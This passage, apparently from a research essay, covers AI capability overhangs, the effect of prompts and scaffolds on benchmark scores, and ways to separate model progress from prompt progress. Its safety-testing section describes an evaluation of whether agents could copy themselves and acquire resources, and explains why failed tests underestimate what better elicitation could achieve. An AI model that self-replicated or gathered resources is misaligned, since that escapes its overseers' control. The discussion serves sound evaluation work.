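The largest estimates are the least reliable, because when extra training barely improves a score, even a modest gain from a prompt converts to a huge amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their extrapolations came out at 1,200,000. The few-shot figure for SuperGLUE has the same weakness. Part of that gain came from WiC, where a single demonstration corrected the form of the answers and increasing the model's size did not, so correcting a misunderstanding can be counted as equivalent to a very large amount of training.

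Not all of these gains count as overhang. Few-shot prompting and chain of thought mostly draw on what is already in the weights, but Toolformer relies on external tools, and InstructGPT's tuning may teach new abilities as well as elicit existing ones. The table is therefore better read as a list of ways to improve a finished model than as a measure of its hidden ability.

More recent work suggests that the gain depends on how good the model already is. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which a strong model wrote a scaffold for a weaker one, on tasks that involved working out what other agents believe and want. Gains were large and reliable, but they were smaller for the better of the weaker models, and a scaffold could make some of those models' right answers wrong. Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable on any fixed test, because a model that already gets most questions right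 has little room to improve. The smaller gains therefore don't show that strong models have less hidden ability on harder tasks.

In these runs, the strong model worked out the structure of the task once and put it into the scaffold, so much of the weaker model's apparent ability came from the stronger one.

### From hidden ability to sudden change

The argument that overhangs could make progress sudden runs as follows:

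1. Models have abilities before anyone sees them.
2. Bringing out such an ability costs little compared with training a new model.
3. So what people see AI do can jump without a new model.

The first premise is true of at least some abilities, such as step-by-step arithmetic and DeBERTa's use of demonstrations. But past cases don't tell us how much is still hidden. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, so the overhang that "Let's think step by step" revealed is largely used up. There may be others as large, but nobody can list them because they haven't been discovered.

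The second premise is true of applying a method but less true of finding one. Adding a sentence to a prompt takes almost no effort or computation. Finding the right sentence took about two years from GPT-3's release, even though a close variant had already been published. Davidson and colleagues leave human labor out of their cost estimates. Running costs can also be high, and they tend to rise. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) summarizes evidence that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation used to answer.

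The two premises are also in tension. If an ability is easy to find, some of the many people who use a model will probably find it early, and little undiscovered ability will build up. A large jump requires an ability that is hard to find but easy to use once found. Chain-of-thought prompting fits that description fairly well, unlike most changes of wording.

The apparent size of a gain from prompting depends on what it is compared with. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 17.9% to 56.9%, a huge improvement for anyone without training data. But the new score was only about two points above the best earlier result, 55%, which came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems, with a second model to choose among its solutions.

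The change was greater on tasks that had attracted less effort. In one of Wei and colleagues' toy tasks, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Lady Gaga" gives "ya". The largest PaLM model's accuracy rose from 7.6% to almost 100%. The demonstrations spelled out the whole procedure, so the prompt may have taught the model part of this ability. Still, the result suggests that surprises are most likely on tasks few people have worked on, because no other method has already produced the same improvement.

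Capability overhangs count against sudden progress in the models themselves. If GPT-3 could already reason step by step in 2020 but people only noticed in 2022, a chart of observed ability would show a jump in 2022 even though the model had not changed. Anyone who uses overhangs to argue that visible ability can jump also has to accept that some past jumps came from prompts, and that the models were improving more steadily than they seemed to be.

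Better prompting does not always make performance rise more smoothly with model size, though. With ordinary demonstrations, PaLM's three sizes scored 4.2%, 7.3% and 42.2% on MultiArith, from smallest to largest, which looks like a sudden rise at the end. With a chain of thought, they scored 15.8%, 73.7% and 94.7%, so the steep rise came between the first two sizes instead of the last two.

A forecast of what the next training run will produce should be based on the models' underlying ability. Someone worried about misuse has more reason to care about what people can get a model to do, which can change suddenly.

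### What a failed safety test establishes

Safety testers often want to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. A success settles the matter, because it shows that the model can do it in at least one setup. A failure leaves it open. If $s(p)$ is the model's score with setup $p$, meaning the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts, then

$$\max_{p \,\in\, \text{tried}} s(p) \;\le\; \max_{p \,\in\, \text{affordable}} s(p)$$

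The tester measures the left side, but what matters for safety is the right side, which is what a determined user could get. Wei and colleagues similarly wrote that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what models can do.

Even when experts write the prompts, the results can fall far short of what a model can do. Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them could not write a chain of thought that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they would have had good reason to report that the model couldn't do it.

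A question with no instructions is still a prompt, and often a poor one. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) uses such prompts to measure what it calls a model's "native" capability. That may be reasonable for a model that reasons without being told to, but a prompt close to a bare question would have missed most of the ability of the InstructGPT model that went from 17.7% to 78.7%.

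Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 test of whether four AI agents could copy themselves and acquire resources. The agents could do the easiest tasks, such as searching files for a password, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. That result was reassuring about those four combinations of model and scaffold, but it was much weaker evidence about what the same models would do in a better scaffold.

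Testers can look for hidden abilities by letting the model write out its reasoning, make many attempts and use tools, and by lightly fine-tuning it. They could also have the strongest available model write the scaffold, as in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. These methods raise measured performance, but they can't show that it has reached the limit of the model's ability.

Looking inside a model might help reveal abilities that prompting misses. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four open models represent what a request calls for: outside information, processing, or a change to some external system. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal vectors got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. The models did substantially worse when asked to classify the same requests after four demonstrations.

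The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on 1,600 labelled requests. The categories follow the researchers' own conventions, such as judging a request by its literal verbs, and four demonstrations may not convey them. So the gap could reflect unclear instructions as much as hidden knowledge. Testers could use a method like this to detect when a model holds more information than its answers reveal, but it wouldn't show that the model can act on that information.

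Because no search for prompts is complete, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers leave a safety buffer by putting protective measures in place before a model reaches the level they consider hazardous. It is hard to decide how large this buffer should be. Suppose a tester had measured the 62-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K with ordinary demonstrations, got 9.6%, and allowed for future methods worth a ninefold increase in compute. The tester would have estimated from the 540-billion-parameter model's score that better prompting could achieve 17.9%, but chain-of-thought prompting raised the smaller model's score to 29.9%.

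A buffer expressed in training compute is least reliable where models score near zero, because the curve of score against compute is often flat there and a small change in score can correspond to almost any amount of compute. Models score near zero, at least at first, on many of the dangerous tasks that testers worry about. Davidson and colleagues give no estimate for tasks that a bare model can't do at all, such as running chemical experiments with laboratory equipment.

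A buffer also has to last as long as the model remains in use. Fine-tuning often costs less than 1% of the original training, and a prompt costs nothing, so many more people can improve a finished model than could have trained it. They include people outside testing teams, such as the goatherd who helped find a new way to use Claude Code. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can test it again when a new method appears, and restrict it if necessary. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer restrict the model, and later models may write better scaffolds for it than any that were available when it was tested.

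## Telling better prompting from better models when looking for sudden progress

A new model often arrives together with a new way of prompting it, and a chart of test scores shows only the combined rise.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a way to compare sudden jumps in very different technologies, by converting each one into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. In symbols,

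$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

where $y$ is the record, $t$ is its date and $r$ is the earlier rate of progress per year. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. A discontinuity is also "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from an established trend.

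AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) applied the method to 38 trends, chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps. Twenty had at least one substantial discontinuity, and ten events produced robust discontinuities of more than a century. The two AI cases, image recognition after AlexNet (a 2012 neural network) and the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, had none above ten years. The AlexNet result is weak evidence because the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to set the trend.

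Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. The tonnage of British warships had eleven substantial discontinuities if the researchers assumed linear or exponential progress, and none if they fitted a hyperbola. On a test scored out of 100, if the record rises by five points a year, even a leap from zero to a perfect score equals only 20 years of progress, so a ten-year threshold will miss most jumps on AI benchmarks.

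A change of prompt can create a discontinuity in test scores even when the models themselves have improved steadily. Suppose scores on a test have risen by two points a year, always with the same prompt. The next year's model is on trend, but its developers use a new prompt that adds 24 points. The best score therefore rises by 26 points, which is 13 years of progress in one year, or a 12-year discontinuity. If the new prompt would also have added 24 points to every earlier model's score, retesting those models with it would raise the whole trend and remove the jump.

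Prompts can also distort the earlier rate of progress. If the newer of two old models was tested with a better prompt, past progress looks faster than it was, so a later jump appears to equal fewer years of progress at that rate.

AI Impacts records the best known result at each date rather than the best possible one. By that rule, a jump that comes from a prompt is a real discontinuity in what people can get AI to do, though not in the models. The same choice comes up with cotton gins, where one could measure what a machine can do in perfect laboratory conditions or what its users produce in a day.

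### Splitting a rise into two parts

Write $s(m, p)$ for the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$. When both change, the total rise is the effect of changing the model while the prompt stays fixed, plus the effect of changing the prompt while the model stays fixed:

$$s(m_1,p_1) - s(m_0,p_0) = \underbrace{[s(m_1,p_0) - s(m_0,p_0)]}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{[s(m_1,p_1) - s(m_1,p_0)]}_{\text{prompt}}$$

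This version changes the model first. Changing the prompt first, on the old model, is equally valid but may give different values for the two parts.

Brown and colleagues published all four of the scores one needs, because they tested every model with and without demonstrations. OpenAI trained these models together, but they can stand in for an old model and a new one. Suppose someone had tested the 350-million-parameter model zero-shot and then the full-size GPT-3 few-shot:

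| Test | 350 million, zero-shot | 350 million, few-shot | 175 billion, zero-shot | 175 billion, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian to English (BLEU) | 2.7 | 20.7 | 19.9 | 39.5 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 54.3% | 40.4% | 76.2% | 86.4% |

The rises from the first column to the last split like this:

| Test | Total rise | Order of changes | Model's share | Prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
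| Romanian to English | 36.8 | Model, then prompt | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Romanian to English | 36.8 | Prompt, then model | 18.8 | 18.0 |
| LAMBADA | 32.1 | Model, then prompt | 21.9 | +10.2 |
| LAMBADA | 32.1 | Prompt, then model | 46.0 | −13.9 |

For Romanian, the prompt accounts for about half of the rise, whether the prompt or the model is changed first. Few-shot prompting alone would have given the small model that half. A chart that compared the small model zero-shot with GPT-3 few-shot would show about twice as much progress as the models made.

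For LAMBADA, there is no single answer to how much of the improvement came from the prompt. The few-shot prompt raised GPT-3's score by 10.2 points and lowered the small model's by 13.9. We can't credit GPT-3's gain to the small model, because the small model couldn't use the prompt. Averaging the results of changing the prompt first and changing the model first gives the prompt a share of about −2 points, which wrongly suggests that it made little difference to either model. It is better to report the 24-point gap between the two effects, which statisticians call an interaction.

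### The LAMBADA record

The history of LAMBADA shows how much a record can depend on which answers a system is allowed to give. Before GPT-2, ordinary language models got at most 19% of the passages right. A different system held the record of 59.23%, but its developers had restricted it to words that already appeared in the passage.

In 2019, GPT-2 scored 52.66% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, which was below the record. With a filter that Radford and colleagues added to rule out common words, it scored 63.24%, above the record. The previous system could only answer with words from the passage, a restriction that would have hurt GPT-2 because 19% of the answers do not appear there. So whether GPT-2 beat the previous system depended on which words each was allowed to answer with.

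By early 2020 the record was 68.0%, from Turing-NLG, a Microsoft model with 17 billion parameters. It beat a model half its size by only 1.5 points, and some researchers took this as a sign that making models bigger was no longer the way forward. GPT-3 scored 76.2% zero-shot a few months later.

Brown and colleagues then replaced the filter with their fill-in-the-blank demonstrations. GPT-3 scored 86.4% this way, and even the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 78.1%, ten points more than Turing-NLG. All eight models did worse with one demonstration than with none, so a tester who stopped after one would have concluded that the format was harmful.

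GPT-3's 18-point lead over Turing-NLG reflects both a better model and a better prompt, because Turing-NLG's published score was obtained without the new format. The four GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion parameters or more gained 9 to 11 points from that format. If Turing-NLG had gained as much, GPT-3's lead would have been about eight points.

The filter, which bans common words, also changes how many years of progress these scores represent. From GPT-2's filtered score to Turing-NLG's, the record rose by about 4.8 points in a year. At that rate, GPT-3's zero-shot score represents 1.7 years of progress and its few-shot score 3.9. If the trend starts from GPT-2's unfiltered score instead, the rate before GPT-3 is 15.3 points a year and the few-shot score represents only 1.2 years, about a third as many. Each trend rests on only two scores, so none of these figures is reliable.

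### When the prompt changes the ranking

On simple question-and-answer tests, the prompt seems to matter less for current models than it did for GPT-3. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes runs of gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Different prompts and sampling settings gave average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that could be due to chance.

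Larger differences still turn up between published scores. Anthropic reported 65% on the same test for a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. That ten-point gap is larger than the gain many new models make over their predecessors. Epoch AI attributes it to differences in the test settings but could not say which ones, because testers often don't report their prompts.

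Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that an instruction to be brief put larger models ahead of smaller ones on problems where they had been behind. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and picked out the 115 on which models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion. Seven models then answered these problems again, with and without an instruction to be brief, such as a 50-word limit for mathematics. The instruction raised the larger models' accuracy from 40.2% to 66.5% and lowered the smaller models' by about three percentage points.

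The smaller models still led overall, but the ranking reversed on two of the five benchmarks. On GSM8K, the smaller models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7. On the science questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, they went from leading by 27.3 points to trailing by 15.9.

These reversals rest on 13 problems from GSM8K and 11 from MMLU. With 13 problems, a lead of 7.7 points is one problem. Hakim had also chosen the problems because the larger models did badly on them, which left those models more room to improve. The study is decent evidence that long answers lower large models' scores somewhat, but it doesn't show that asking for short answers would reverse the ranking on either full benchmark.

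### Agents and their scaffolds

For AI agents, the counterpart of the prompt is the scaffold (or harness), the code that runs the model in steps. The best-studied test is SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix 500 real bugs in open-source software. Switching only the scaffold can change the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to Epoch AI.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that, among leading models on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a related test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues similarly write that, in some cases, asking which scaffold someone is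 running makes nearly as much sense as asking which model.

Other analyses give the model a much larger role. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, splits an agent's ability into three parts:

$$\text{ability} = \text{model} + \text{scaffold} + \text{pair}$$

The last term covers effects specific to one model in one scaffold, much like the interaction on LAMBADA. Across 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, differences between models made up 53% of the variance in ability, differences between scaffolds 38%, and specific model-scaffold pairs 9%. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one scaffold, so it was hardly possible to separate the effects of models and scaffolds. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, they were 88%, 8% and 4%.

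These findings disagree less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, while Bulut's runs were submitted over almost three years, during which models improved enormously. A scaffold can easily determine which of two current models scores higher and still explain little of the progress since 2023. The risk of mistaking a better scaffold for a sudden improvement in models is therefore greatest when comparing models released a few months apart.

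*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares raw scores from SWE-bench Verified instead. The typical gap between best and worst scores was 15.6 points for a model run in several scaffolds and 12.0 points for a scaffold run with several models. A scaffold can also change while keeping the same name. The company EPAM submitted its agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times, and it fixed 198, then 277, then 314 of the 500 faults.

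This weakens one of Bulut's more striking examples. EPAM's agent gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%, which looks like another case, after LAMBADA, of a method that suits one model and not another. But 53% is the average of those three submissions, which range from 40% to 63%, so a change in EPAM's software could account for much of the contrast.

Small tests make such effects hard to establish. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports tests of three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks from *τ*-bench, which tests agents on customer service. GPT-4o's score varied from 40% to 67% across the scaffolds, and a scaffold with demonstrations tripled the gap between a larger and a smaller Claude model. But with 15 tasks, each one is worth 6.7 points, and repeating one of the runs changed its score by 13 points.

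Scaffolds also change how a model goes about a task. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5 looked at images in 3% of cases when run in Claude Code and in 62% when run in another scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) concludes from such differences that the effects of model and scaffold "are not cleanly separable".

Model rankings usually change less than scores when the scaffold changes. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) offers a plausible reason: it is hard to build a scaffold good enough to make a weak model outperform a much stronger one. Stable rankings are less useful for measuring a discontinuity than for choosing a model, because measuring a discontinuity requires knowing how far ahead the new model is.

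Even the ranking of models can change with the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a test of web browsing to 0.85 on CORE-Bench, with wide margins of error.

### Four remedies and their biases

Testers could use the same prompt or scaffold for every model, so that better prompting doesn't add to the measured gain. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually enough for comparing models. But the result holds only for that prompt, and its bias depends on when the prompt was chosen. A prompt designed for recent models can make old ones look worse than they were. On LAMBADA, the model's share of the rise is 46.0 points with the fill-in-the-blank format and 21.9 with the older one. A prompt kept from years ago can instead hide abilities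 that new models show only with newer methods.

This second worry is behind a common criticism of METR, which estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. METR mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent real-world improvement came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and that METR's chart would miss this improvement.

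METR tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) by rerunning two models it had already measured, this time in their makers' own scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the statistical resamples, nearly a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex in only 14.5%. On these tasks, METR's fixed scaffolds seem to have barely lowered the models' scores. But the agents worked alone, while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, so the critic could still be right about everyday work.

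The alternative is to look for the best prompt for each model, which comes closest to measuring what the model can do. On LAMBADA, the small model's better score is 54.3% and GPT-3's is 86.4%, so the whole 32.1-point rise counts as an improvement in the model. On Romanian, the rise between the best scores is 18.8 instead of 36.8.

Developers have most reason to search for prompts for their newest model, which can bias comparisons with older ones. The more prompts they try, the more they gain from luck. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good, but chance moves each measured score independently, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 5.6 points too high on average. Testing the top-scoring prompt on new questions removes this error, but not the advantage of a longer search.

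A third option is to re-test old models with new methods, as Samuel did with DeBERTa. This is the most direct way to tell whether a jump came from the prompt, because it supplies the old model's score with the new prompt, which is normally missing. It still tends to favor new models, since people develop new methods on the models they have at the time. If a re-test lowers the score, as it would on LAMBADA, the tester should keep the old score. Many old models are also no longer available, or have changed since their first tests. METR's check is a rare example of a re-test, and it covered models only months old.

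Re-testing an older model with a newer prompting method also changes what its score measures. GPT-3's score with chain-of-thought prompting, for example, belongs in a chart of what models could do, but not in a chart of what people could do with them at the time.

Finally, testers can report the effects of both the model and the prompt by running every model with every prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a grid as one of two valid designs; the other is a single fixed scaffold. Of these remedies, only a grid lets testers see whether a prompt's effect depends on the model. They can also count a jump as progress in the model only to the extent that it appears with both the old prompt and the new one. By that standard, GPT-3's advantage over the small model is at least 17.2 points on Romanian and 21.9 on LAMBADA.

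Grids are expensive, and adding more test questions is no substitute for adding more scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues show that, with unlimited questions, the reliability of a ranking of models is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5 and four give 0.8. On the nine benchmarks they studied, which cost over $47,000 to run, unlimited extra questions would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1.

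Most grids have gaps, and they are not random, because people tend to run a model in the scaffold that suits it. Statistical estimates can't yet fill these gaps precisely. Bulut's predictions for unseen combinations of model and scaffold were off by 7.4 points on average, slightly worse than averaging the same model's other runs.

The main tools for spotting an acceleration have these problems too. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), METR's measure, which kept its scaffolds fairly constant, has saturated. Epoch AI looks for faster growth in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Combining them dilutes the effect of an odd prompt on any single test, but a general improvement in scaffolds would still raise the index because it would raise many scores at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which also puts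 many benchmarks on a common scale, notes that results from outside sources, including those on MMLU, generally do not use the same scaffold for different models.
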